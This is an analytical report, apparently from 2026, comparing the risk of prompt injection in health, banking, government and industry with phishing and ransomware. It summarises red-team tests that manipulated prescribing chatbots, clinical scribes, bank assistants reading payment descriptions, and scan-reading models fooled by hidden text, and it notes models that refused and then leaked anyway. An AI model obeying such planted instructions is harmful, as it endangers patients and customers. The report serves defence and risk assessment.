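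A company that identifies an injection may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. Security firms that investigate breaches for clients may know of cases they can't publish. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore much weaker evidence about targeted attacks than about the public web, where several teams have looked and mostly found pranks.

Because of these gaps, the scan could have missed a few successful thefts or many, and scanning the same archive again wouldn't show how many. The bank can learn more about its own risk by keeping records of what its assistant reads and does, and by checking disputed payments against those records.

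## Evidence from healthcare, finance, government and infrastructure

Security researchers found serious flaws in two banks' AI assistants in 2026, and both banks fixed them. In healthcare, testers have bypassed the rules of two products that patients or doctors use, but nobody has reported that either test changed a prescription or exposed a patient's record. The highest attack success rates come from laboratory experiments in which general-purpose models did medical tasks without the protections a hospital would add. US and allied agencies have published guidance advising energy and water operators to keep language models away from safety decisions.

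### Healthcare

#### A prescribing service in Utah

Doctronic, a US telehealth company, runs an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions for patients in Utah. The pilot, which became public in January 2026, operates under a program that lets state officials waive laws for AI companies. That month Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, attacked Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the testers fed it fake regulatory updates and got it to triple the usual dose of the painkiller OxyContin, spread false claims about vaccines and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), they had also extracted parts of its system prompt.

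Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-CEO, replied that Mindgard hadn't tested the system Utah uses. He said the Utah system can renew only medicines a doctor has already prescribed, from a fixed list of 190, and checks doses against outside databases. Doctronic excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin from all its programs. Utah's Office of AI Policy told MedCity News that it had known about such risks before the pilot began and had designed several layers of safeguards against them. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his company couldn't prove or disprove that a separate system existed.

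If Pavelle's description is accurate, a patient who fools the Utah chatbot still can't get OxyContin from it, because ordinary software controls which drugs it can renew. A transfer limit enforced by a bank's payment system gives the same protection. Mindgard's test shows that the public chatbot, which people also use for medical advice, gave dangerous advice under light pressure, but it neither confirms nor refutes Pavelle's description.

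SC Media reports that most of Mindgard's manipulations ended with the session, but the testers also got false information into the notes the chatbot writes for clinicians. A tripled dose could therefore reach a doctor in an official-looking summary. Doctronic says a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it, so the outcome would depend on whether the physician noticed the error.

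That review was still in place in Utah in July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the program. Alan Smith, the board's head, pointed out that the list of medicines includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. The state or the company has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

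Smith's concern applies even if nobody attacks the system, and it shows a limit of the fixed list. Pavelle doubts that there is much of a black market for statins, and he is probably right that few people would attack the chatbot to get them. But excluding drugs that people want to misuse is much easier than excluding every drug that might harm the wrong patient.

Doctronic has published little that would help outsiders judge its system. As of July, its only paper on the technology was by its own scientists, who found that its diagnoses matched those of human doctors in 80% of 500 consultations. That figure doesn't measure how well the system handles renewals or resists attack. The company also seems to have handled Mindgard's report poorly. Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and got an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. When Mindgard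 wrote again to say that the flaws remained, Doctronic closed the ticket a second time.

#### A note-taking tool in New Zealand

Heidi is an AI scribe, a tool that writes clinical notes for doctors. Green's *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* reports that Health NZ, New Zealand's public health service, provides it to 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff in emergency departments. Mindgard got Heidi to rewrite its own rules. Heidi then offered diagnoses, which a scribe isn't supposed to do, and explained how a doctor could steal a patient's identity.

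Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, called this an overclaim. He said a user would have to deliberately manipulate the tool in their own session and then choose to act on the result, and he compared this to getting forbidden content from any general-purpose AI. He also said Heidi had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard contacted the company. Health NZ described it as a minor issue confined to one test session, and both organisations said it had revealed no patient data. Green cites Australian media reports that Australia's medicines regulator is reviewing the product.

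Welsh is mostly right about malicious users. A doctor who wants to steal a patient's identity already has access to the patient's records and gains little from a chatbot's advice. Mindgard's better argument is that honest doctors may trust a scribe more than an ordinary chatbot because their hospital approved it, and so start asking it for diagnoses. But the test didn't measure how people use the tool.

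The testers attacked both products as users, so neither test shows whether an outsider could plant instructions in material the tool reads about a patient.

#### Experiments on general-purpose models

Three published experiments did plant instructions, though in general-purpose models and not in a hospital's own product.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three inexpensive models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The 12 scenarios included a patient with diabetes and one with nausea in pregnancy. Partway through each conversation, a program added hidden text to the patient's message. The text either promoted a treatment in terms that suited the patient's case or cited made-up studies and guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the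 model then recommended something unsafe.

The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), including every conversation with GPT-4o mini and Gemini and 30 of 36 with Claude. In 75 of the 108, the unsafe recommendation persisted even after the patient asked whether the treatment was safe. In another 108 conversations without hidden text, the models made the unsafe recommendation only four times, so the injections caused the difference.

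Five doctors had rated how much harm each recommendation could do. The moderate cases included recommending red ginseng for diabetes, which might delay proper treatment. The worst included recommending thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The paper reports success in 33 of 36 extremely harmful cases and 42 of 45 highly harmful ones, but its list of scenarios implies that these two figures are swapped. Both success rates are above 90%.

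Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of October 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Newer models have since replaced all three, and 15 attempts at one scenario are too few to give a precise rate. The result is still notable because thalidomide's danger in pregnancy is well known.

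The study's weakness is how much access it gives the attacker. The researchers altered the patient's message on its way to the model, which a criminal might do through a malicious browser extension. But an extension with that much control could often change the answer on the patient's screen without fooling the model. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the models couldn't tell a fake guideline from a real one. Mindgard misled Doctronic's chatbot in the same way. Lee and colleagues overstate the risk by calling it "an imminent threat", since they tested no clinic's product and no clinician checked the advice.

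An attack would be more realistic if the hospital used a model to read medical images. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that hospitals routinely receive scans from outside practices, sometimes on an unprotected disc. Someone could therefore plant text in a scan before it arrives.

The researchers used images from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly visible cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs of skin. They made 594 attacks that told a model to overlook the cancer, with the text in the prompt, in the image itself or in the image before it. Here is how often each model missed the cancer:

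| Model | Without an injection | With an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Text too small or too faint for most people to notice worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. The Claude models resisted faint text better. Clusmann and colleagues found that having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer didn't solve the problem. An instruction to answer ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

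The first column shows that the models miss 17–41% of obvious cancers even without an attack, so they aren't fit to read scans unsupervised. A hospital that used them safely would already have a radiologist looking at every image, who would probably see a visible tumour regardless of the model's output. The attack would be more dangerous with a model accurate enough for the hospital to stop checking.

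Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, extended this work to video. They tested four models on 100 clips of operations and endoscopies, with tasks such as detecting bleeding or a surgical sponge. False text on the screen throughout a clip lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 50% and of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 16%. Text that appeared only briefly lowered accuracy less, to between 71% and 73% for Gemini.

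The attack could also cause false alarms. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen was right 70% of the time, but only 3% of the time when the text indicated bleeding. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. When the models were under attack, it raised Qwen's detection rate for real bleeding from 42% to 67% but lowered the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%.

To carry out this attack during an operation, someone would first have to break into the link between the camera and the model, for example by compromising the connection to a cloud service. The study is mainly a warning to the developers of future surgical assistants, and Zhang and colleagues present it as one.

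#### What medical regulators ask for

According to Lee and colleagues, US and European rules for medical AI focus on bias and performance under normal conditions, and don't require developers to test their products against attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it hadn't authorised any AI chatbots. Doctronic considers its service part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts think the service falls under the FDA's authority. A prescribing chatbot can therefore reach patients in one state without a federal review of its security.

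NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that staff who use AI scribes must check the notes before adding them to a patient's record.

### Finance

#### Two banks' own assistants

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, April 2026) described a flaw at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The current version from their company, Blue41, is titled *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant* and no longer names the bank.

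Anyone who sends money can attach a short description. In Blue41's test, the attacker sent the customer €0.02 with instructions in that description. When the customer asked the assistant for her recent transactions, it read the description and showed her a phishing message that looked like the bank's request to confirm her identity. The message could include her actual transactions, which would make it much more convincing than most phishing emails.

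The bank had filters against injection, but the text looked too much like an ordinary payment description to trigger them. The customer would still have had to fall for the message, so the demonstration shows a new way to deliver phishing rather than a direct theft. It also shows that an assistant can endanger customers even when it can only read data and answer questions. Blue41 and the bank then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the flaw. Blue41 sells the kind of monitoring it recommends, and it doesn't say how many attempts the attack took.

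Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more serious flaw at an unnamed business bank. Positive Security was a customer of the bank and was trying out its new assistant, which can search transactions and add payees. The bank's website treated parts of the assistant's answers as code, an old web vulnerability called cross-site scripting. An outsider could place code where the assistant would read and repeat it, such as in an invoice, and that code would then run in the customer's logged-in session.

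Positive Security stopped after retrieving its own email address from the account. It says multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity from the customer, was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

The attack worked when the researchers uploaded a prepared invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee. They also tried putting instructions in payment descriptions, but typed some of them into the chat instead to avoid sending many suspicious transfers through a live bank. An attack that needs only the transfers is plausible, but they didn't demonstrate one.

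The researchers reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank at first thought it affected only the user's own session, which would have been true if only the user could carry out the attack. The bank fixed the flaw after the researchers explained how an outsider could exploit it, and when they retested the assistant on 15 July, the attack no longer worked. As with SearchLeak, fixing an ordinary web bug stopped the attack even though the model could still treat data as instructions.

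Two separate teams chose payment descriptions for prompt injection. This makes sense because a stranger who knows a customer's account details can send text to her assistant with a payment of a cent or two. Other banks whose assistants read payment descriptions have good reason to test for the same problem.

It is hard to say how many banks' assistants have this kind of flaw. Within two minutes, Positive Security found the first sign of the flaw it reported, but it notes that testers can't look for such flaws without the right kind of business account. Banks may have fewer published flaws than office software partly because fewer outsiders can examine their assistants.

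Positive Security also cites a June 2026 report that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts. Banks also use support assistants, though no bank was involved in this case.

#### General-purpose models in the role of a bank

An article in Corporate Compliance Insights describes tests of 24 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, each set up as a bank's customer service assistant. All of them could be exploited, with attack success rates from 1% to more than 64%. Some disclosed internal rules about who qualifies for credit. Others said they couldn't help and then gave the information anyway, so a bank that monitors its assistant by counting refusals would miss these leaks.

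These weren't real banks' products. The wide range matters because a bank whose model fails 1% of the time has a very different problem from one whose model fails 64% of the time. Tests of payment agents, such as the one in which four of 26 models paid for a fake software licence, have the same limitation. They show what a model might do with a payment tool, but not whether a bank's own checks would stop the payment.

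#### What financial regulators say

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has not created separate rules for language models. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA says its existing rules still apply when firms use generative AI (Taft, *AI in the Crosshairs*). It also stresses human oversight (Mondaq, *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI and Cyber Risk Management and Governance*). In January, FINRA added a discussion of agents, which may work across several systems and data sources (Sheppard Mullin, *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI*).

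In a June 2026 paper, the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR, 2026), an industry group, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks of AI agents. It recommends giving each agent as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for high-impact actions and adding "circuit breakers" that can stop an agent.

In May 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on a different threat, the danger that advanced AI models pose to firms' cybersecurity. Pinsent Masons reports that the European Central Bank has sent banks a similar warning, asking them to protect internet-facing systems first and consider replacing old technology later. This is sensible advice against criminals who use AI to break into banks, but a bank could follow all of it and still have an assistant that obeys instructions written in a payment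 description.

### Government

Health NZ is a public body, so the test of Heidi is also evidence about a tool that government staff use. Utah's pilot is a public-sector case in a weaker sense, because the state permits and supervises the service but a private company runs it. Neither case shows how well a chatbot that answers questions about taxes, benefits or permits would resist an attack, because such a chatbot has different data, tools and attackers.

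The Utah case shows how a government can assess this kind of risk. The state gave oversight of the pilot to a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors. Smith says he and his colleagues on the medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, and that officials were mostly accepting the company's word. When Mindgard's findings came out, the state likewise described its safeguards. An independent test of the pilot system would have made that response more convincing.

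Government offices also use general-purpose software. A ministry, hospital or bank that used Microsoft 365 Copilot before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak was presumably exposed to the same flaw as any other customer, but this doesn't show that anyone attacked these customers. The breaches of Mexican government agencies were a different kind of case, because the attacker didn't target the agencies' own AI.

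### Energy, water and industry

Power stations, water plants and factories run on operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from seven countries, including the US, published guidance on using AI there. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes which kinds of AI typically work at which level of a plant:

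| Level | Examples of what AI does there | Usual kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers on individual machines | Detect anomalies, balance loads | Small predictive models |
| Control rooms and site-wide supervision | Spot early signs of faults, predict maintenance, recommend actions to operators | Mainly predictive models |
| Business networks | Improve workflows, analyse data from the plant | Includes language models and agents |

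On this account, language models mostly help staff on the business side and don't control equipment. A predictive model that reads temperatures and pressures can fail in other ways, but it has no written instructions to confuse with its data, so prompt injection is mainly a concern on the business side.

The guidance describes typical and potential uses and isn't a survey, so some plants may differ. It notes that suppliers increasingly build AI into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. It advises operators to find out what AI their equipment contains and to insist on being able to switch it off.

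CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Their main reason is reliability, since a model can make up plausible but false information without any attacker. They list prompt injection as one of many risks, alongside poor data, false alarms and operators losing the skill to run the plant by hand.

The guidance also recommends sending data out of the plant's control network without giving the AI system standing access back into it. If an attacker fools a model on the business network, the model can produce a false report but can't send a command to a pump. An operator who believes the report could still take the wrong action, so the guidance also tells operators to check AI output against other sensors and to keep a way to return to manual or traditional control.

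This guidance is expert advice and doesn't measure how often injections succeed. WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, passed it on to its members. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) warns that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems, but the warning is about attacks in general, not prompt injection.

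The only claim of an actual finding comes from Deep and colleagues, who say their company, Swept AI, tested products for "a nationwide critical support infrastructure client" and found severe prompt injection and data theft flaws in products already in use. They don't identify the client, its sector or the products, or say how the suppliers responded. Nobody else can check the claim, and it doesn't show that any equipment was at risk.

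### Why the same flaw can do more harm in one place than another

Whether an injection does serious damage depends less on the sector than on what the application can access and what happens to its output. Hospitals are a good example because their records are so sensitive. Unlike a stolen card number, a leaked diagnosis can't be cancelled. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of the risks in health systems, warns that a poorly secured model with access to confidential patient data could cause serious privacy breaches.

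*We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* (2026), an opinion piece in Digital Health, describes how to limit such a breach by giving an AI scribe the same access as the person using it. Suppliers may instead give the scribe the access of a generic "clinician". It can then show a nurse records that she isn't allowed to open, and an injection could reach those records too. If the scribe has only the nurse's permissions, an attacker who fools it gets no more access than she has.

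It also matters whether someone can undo the result. A wrong sentence in a draft letter is easy to correct, but a patient may take the wrong dose before anyone notices, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment. Both EFR and the industrial guidance therefore recommend a human decision before the most consequential actions. In Positive Security's case, requiring a second proof of identity served as this check, because the attacker's code alone couldn't supply that proof.

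Human review is limited by the information the reviewer has. A doctor who checks a scribe's notes can compare them with her own memory of the visit, but a doctor who approves a prescription renewal from a chatbot's summary may never have met the patient. If the summary contains a false dose, she can catch it only by checking the earlier prescription or another source that the attacker couldn't change.

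Reviewers also need time. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-CEO, hopes that AI will let doctors manage thousands more patients. But each doctor would then have much less time per patient, so the savings that make these services attractive would come partly from weaker safety review. The industrial guidance describes a related problem, in which frequent false alarms distract operators and cause further mistakes.

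Old systems add to the difficulty. Many industrial sites rely on equipment that predates current data standards, which makes it harder to connect to AI. Hospitals still exchange scans on discs, and Clusmann and colleagues describe hospital cybersecurity as chronically underfunded. Separating networks helps, as long as the hospital or plant doesn't later open a connection for the convenience of using an AI tool.

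Narrow permissions are the most dependable of these protections because they don't require anyone to notice an attack, but they can restrict a system too much. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, says Doctronic's system has been overly cautious and often passes uncontroversial renewals to a doctor. For a service that handles blood thinners, this is much better than approving renewals it shouldn't, but the company will be under pressure to reduce these referrals.

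## Urgency compared with phishing, ransomware and privilege escalation

Phishing and ransomware cause far more recorded harm than prompt injection. Ransomware featured in 48% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois and colleagues, 2026), which covers the year to October 2025. Nobody has a comparable count for prompt injection. The main breach and crime statistics have no separate category for it, so its absence from them is weak evidence that it does little harm. How urgent prompt injection is for a particular company depends mostly on whether it has given an AI system access to private data or payments.

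### Where each threat fits in an attack

A single attack can include all three of the older threats. Suppose a criminal uses a phishing email to get a bank clerk's password. Her account can't reach much, so he exploits a weakness in the bank's network to gain an administrator's rights, which is privilege escalation. He then uses ransomware to encrypt the bank's files and demands money.

The urgency of prompt injection is therefore hard to compare with that of ransomware, because injection is a method and ransomware is closer to an outcome. The criminal could replace the phishing email with instructions for the clerk's AI assistant and keep the rest of his plan. The flaw that let a planted instruction run code through GitHub Copilot would have been useful for such an attack. If the attack ended with encrypted files, investigators would probably record it as ransomware.

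Prompt injection could also replace the middle step, privilege escalation. An intruder with the clerk's limited access might plant text in a shared document and wait for an assistant with wider access to read it.

Jailbreaks can add to the older threats, because criminals use AI systems to prepare ordinary attacks. Verizon studied data on 793 users Anthropic had taken action against for malicious cyber activity. The median user had sought help with about 15 attack techniques. Of the techniques for getting into a victim's systems, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploitation of software vulnerabilities. Any resulting harm would be recorded as phishing or hacking. The data doesn't show how many of these users had to bypass a safeguard. Phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years, so AI doesn't seem to have made it much more successful against organisations.

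### Indirect injection as phishing aimed at a machine

An attacker who plants instructions in an email to a bank's AI assistant works much like a phisher. Neither can reach the bank's data directly, so each writes to a person or system that can, and makes the message look like ordinary business. Each message costs almost nothing to send, so the attack can be worthwhile even if most attempts fail.

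Phishing is a useful comparison because companies have never found a complete fix for it either. In the simulated phishing campaigns that Verizon analysed, the median click rate was 1.4% for email and about 2% for phone calls and text messages, though the second figure comes from only 35 campaigns. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, 0.5% to 8.5% of injection attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These rates aren't really comparable, since a click only begins a phishing attack, whereas a success in the contest meant that the agent had completed the harmful action. But companies already manage the risk of phishing by assuming that somebody will click and limiting what the attacker gains.

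Fooling a model has some advantages for an attacker over fooling a person. Employees vary in what they fall for, while every customer's assistant may run on the same model, so a text that fools one may fool many. An employee who realises she has clicked on a bad link can warn her security team, but the victim of an attack like EchoLeak, the silent data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot, would have noticed nothing to report.

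The bank's one advantage is that it can remove the payment tool from its assistant for every customer in an afternoon, whereas it can't stop its staff from making payments.

Direct injection is more like what Verizon calls pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story and adapts it as the conversation continues. For example, an attacker might call a help desk posing as an employee who needs a new password. Pretexting was the first step in 6% of breaches. Verizon notes that it is hard to train support staff to refuse these callers while still helping everyone else. The reported takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot suggest that a company still has this problem after replacing its help desk with an AI assistant.

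### Jailbreaking as privilege escalation

Brodt and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the privilege escalation stage of their seven-stage attack model. They acknowledge that a language model has no user accounts or administrator rights in the usual sense. They use "privilege" to mean the extent to which the model will do things that it can do but that its training or system prompt forbids.

A jailbreak, however, makes a model more compliant without giving it new access rights. With privilege escalation, by contrast, an intruder who becomes an administrator can run commands that the computer previously refused. A patient who jailbreaks a clinic's assistant may get it to try to open another patient's record, but the records system will still block the request if the assistant doesn't have permission.

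The analogy between jailbreaking and privilege escalation works better if the model's refusal is the only barrier. If the assistant can open every record and only its system prompt restricts it to the patient's own, a jailbreak would have the same effect as privilege escalation, but so would an injection that doesn't trigger a refusal.

Brokers also sell access to networks that they or others have broken into. In the offers Verizon examined, an ordinary account typically cost around $700 and an administrator's account around $1,300. Buyers pay more for an administrator's account because it lets them skip privilege escalation. Jailbreaking a victim's chatbot would let them skip it only if the chatbot already had an administrator's access.

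### Whether the statistics could record an injection

Verizon classifies attacks using a public vocabulary called VERIS, which defines social attacks as those that exploit people. Its definition of a person as a target includes the remark "No AI chatbots allowed." The same email would therefore count as a social attack if it tricked a clerk, but not if it tricked her AI assistant.

A prompt injection could count as hacking, which the VERIS vocabulary defines broadly enough to cover most ways of getting around a security mechanism. A guide to VERIS from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a security research group, lists some specific kinds of injection, such as XPath injection, an attack on certain data queries. It also lists broad labels such as "Abuse of functionality" and "Other". An investigator could put a prompt injection under one of the broad labels, but readers couldn't identify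 it from the totals.

A count of breaches can leave out costly injections and may include trivial ones, because Verizon calls an incident a breach only when an unauthorised party has definitely obtained data. If the bank's assistant pays a fake invoice, the customer may lose thousands of dollars without any data leaving the bank. But a stranger who extracts a harmless system prompt has arguably caused a breach, since the prompt is internal data.

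The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 26 crime types, none of them specific to attacks on AI systems. A customer whose AI assistant paid a fake invoice might report this as business email compromise, a type of fraud that often diverts payments, or as "Other". The FBI also labels 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, as AI-related, but this label seems to refer to criminals' use of AI, which the report covers in a separate chapter, rather than to attacks on AI systems.

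MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains several security catalogues, now lists prompt injection as a distinct software weakness. According to its *Updates* (2026), MITRE also added AI-focused techniques to the October 2026 edition of ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods. Such entries may help investigators label future cases consistently, but they don't show how many cases have already occurred.

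Ransomware is much harder to miss than prompt injection because the victim receives a demand for money. The ransomware total may even be somewhat too high. Verizon reports that ransomware gangs recycle old breaches and invent new ones to look more successful, and it collected more bulk data on the gangs' activity this year than before. The gap between ransomware and injection is therefore probably smaller than the published figures suggest, but there is no good way to estimate by how much.

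### How often each threat occurs

The two largest sources give very different impressions of phishing and ransomware:

| Threat | Verizon: share of breaches | FBI: complaints in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 48% | 3,611 |
| Phishing | 16% began with it | 191,561 (includes spoofing) |
| Privilege escalation | No overall figure | No category |
| Prompt injection | No category | No category |

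The FBI received 53 phishing complaints for every ransomware complaint, but in Verizon's breach data, ransomware appears in three times as many breaches as phishing. The two sources count different things, since anyone who receives a fraudulent message can complain to the FBI, while Verizon includes only organisations that lost data. A bank setting priorities should give more weight to Verizon's figures, because they describe what happens to organisations.

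Attackers break in by exploiting software vulnerabilities more often than by phishing. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and 13% with stolen or misused passwords. Together with phishing and pretexting, these account for about two-thirds of breaches. Some of the remaining third could have begun with a prompt injection, but the data contain no evidence that many did.

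For privilege escalation, Verizon examined a smaller set of incidents with unusually detailed records. In 20% of them, attackers extracted stored credentials from a computer's operating system, which can give them a more powerful account. In 9%, they exploited a software vulnerability to gain extra rights, though another figure in the same passage implies 17%. Either way, most of these attackers evidently didn't need such a vulnerability.

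IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) provides the best figure for attacks on AI. It studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and more than 20% had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The figure for ransomware was 39%, so attacks on AI appear to be about half as common.

These attacks on AI clearly weren't all prompt injections. IBM's category includes any breach that targeted an AI model or application, and the most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). IBM's summaries don't include the number that involved injection. If a quarter did, that would be about 30 organisations, or 5% of the sample. Since every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, the share among all organisations must be lower.

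IBM's study is still important evidence. IBM calculated an average loss from prompt injection, so some organisations must have reported losses, whereas none of the web scans found a confirmed victim. But IBM doesn't name the organisations or describe their cases, so outsiders can't check whether they all meant the same thing by "prompt injection".

#### Critical sectors

The older methods also account for many breaches in critical sectors. This table uses Verizon's figures for three of them:

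| Sector | Confirmed breaches | Began with a software vulnerability | Began with phishing | Began with credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Government | 2,410 | 40% | 20% | 8% |

The FBI describes ransomware as one of the threats that critical infrastructure organisations report most. The ten most reported variants mainly affected manufacturing, healthcare and government facilities.

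Hospitals lose a lot of data through mistakes such as sending records to the wrong person. In Verizon's reports, such mistakes have been among healthcare's three most common breach patterns every year since 2014. A hospital that has never had a prompt injection attack may protect more patients by improving how it addresses letters than by buying an injection detector.

Utilities are different because spying was a motive in 71% of their 597 breaches. A criminal who can make money from phishing has little reason to study an assistant for three months, as EchoLeak's discoverers did, but a foreign intelligence service might find that worthwhile, especially if the victim never noticed the attack. Utilities and government offices may therefore face sophisticated injections earlier than their breach records suggest.

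### What an incident costs

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports an average loss of $5.89 million for prompt injection, 18% more than the $4.99 million average for all breaches in the study. The only type of attack on AI that cost more was model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training data, at $6.07 million.

The difference could easily be an accident of a small sample. If 20 organisations reported injections and one lost $23 million, the other 19 would have lost an average of $4.99 million, the same as the average for all breaches. IBM would need to publish the number of cases, and preferably the median loss, before anyone could rule this out.

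The type of victim might also explain the high average cost. IBM puts the average breach in financial services at $6.3 million. If many of the organisations hit by injection were banks, their average would be high for reasons unrelated to injection. The companies most likely to run AI agents may also be larger than average and have more to lose.

IBM's $5.89 million is also easy to confuse with its $6 million average for "AI-enabled" breaches. Attackers in those breaches used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation or malware, and the victim might not have had any AI of its own.

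Losses reported to the FBI are much smaller, averaging $1,127 per complaint for phishing or spoofing and $8,950 for ransomware. Neither is among the FBI's top ten crime types by total loss. But the FBI calls its ransomware figure artificially low, because it normally excludes lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no loss at all.

The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses for all of 2025, but that figure leaves out much of the damage. Verizon describes the April 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, which disrupted online sales and stock systems for weeks and cost an estimated £300 million, more than nine times the FBI's total. The ransom itself is usually a small part of the damage. In Verizon's data, 69% of victims didn't pay in 2025, and the median payment was $139,875.

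Phishing losses have a similar problem, because the FBI lists phishing separately from many of the crimes it makes possible. Business email compromise cost victims about $3 billion, or $123,000 per complaint, and some of those frauds presumably began with a phishing message.

These figures don't show that an injection costs more or less than another way of committing the same crime. If an attacker steals a hospital's patient records, the hospital has to notify the same patients whether the attacker tricked a nurse or an AI assistant. Ransomware costs more because it also stops the hospital from working. An injection could cause similar disruption only if the assistant could run code or change important systems.

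### Which threats are growing

Ransomware rose from 44% to 48% of breaches in Verizon's data and from 34% to 39% in IBM's. It has become less profitable per victim, since the share of victims that refused to pay rose from 65% to 69% and the median payment fell by about 7%. Verizon suggests that this pushes gangs to attack more organisations, so attacks may not fall even if payments do.

Phishing stayed at 16% of first steps in attacks. Exploitation of software vulnerabilities changed the most, rising from 20% to 31% in a single year. No comparable figure exists for privilege escalation.

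Injection attempts also seem to be increasing, though the evidence is weak. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious web pages but gave no starting number, and Check Point reported a fivefold rise in longer malicious prompts over only two months. Neither company measured successful attacks. IBM's often-quoted 56% increase is in AI-enabled breaches, not attacks on AI.

Ransomware is therefore growing from a high level, while injection may be growing quickly from a level that nobody has measured, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. If injections rose from 10 a year to 50, that would be a much faster increase than ransomware's, but it would add only 40 cases.

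### Whether a fix exists

Prompt injection is often treated as especially urgent because it has no complete fix inside current models, but fixable flaws can also do a great deal of damage before organisations patch them. Verizon found that organisations had fully patched only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full patch was 43 days.

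Privilege escalation is mostly a problem of permissions. Verizon's analysis of recommended protections found that restricting permissions helps against about 65% of known techniques for gaining rights or stealing credentials, while installing patches helps against about 10%. Many organisations haven't restricted permissions well. At 16% of organisations in one dataset, an intruder with an ordinary account had a chance of roughly 80% or more of taking over a key administrator's account or system.

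The FBI recommends offline backups against ransomware. They let victims restore their files without paying, but don't help if the criminals threaten to publish a stolen copy. Against phishing, requiring a second proof of identity makes a stolen password less useful. In one of Verizon's datasets, 37% of organisations had a cloud administrator account without this protection.

Injection fits this pattern surprisingly well. David C advises organisations to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it, but a company can still limit what its assistant can do. According to IBM, 92% of the organisations that suffered an attack on AI lacked proper AI access controls.

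That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many other organisations lacked access controls. IBM also reports that 40% of all the organisations studied had access controls on their AI models and data. Combining the two figures suggests that about 31% of organisations without these controls suffered an attack on their AI, compared with about 4% of those with them. These estimates are rough because the two questions may have used different definitions. Organisations with good controls are probably more careful in other ways too, so the controls may explain only part of the difference.

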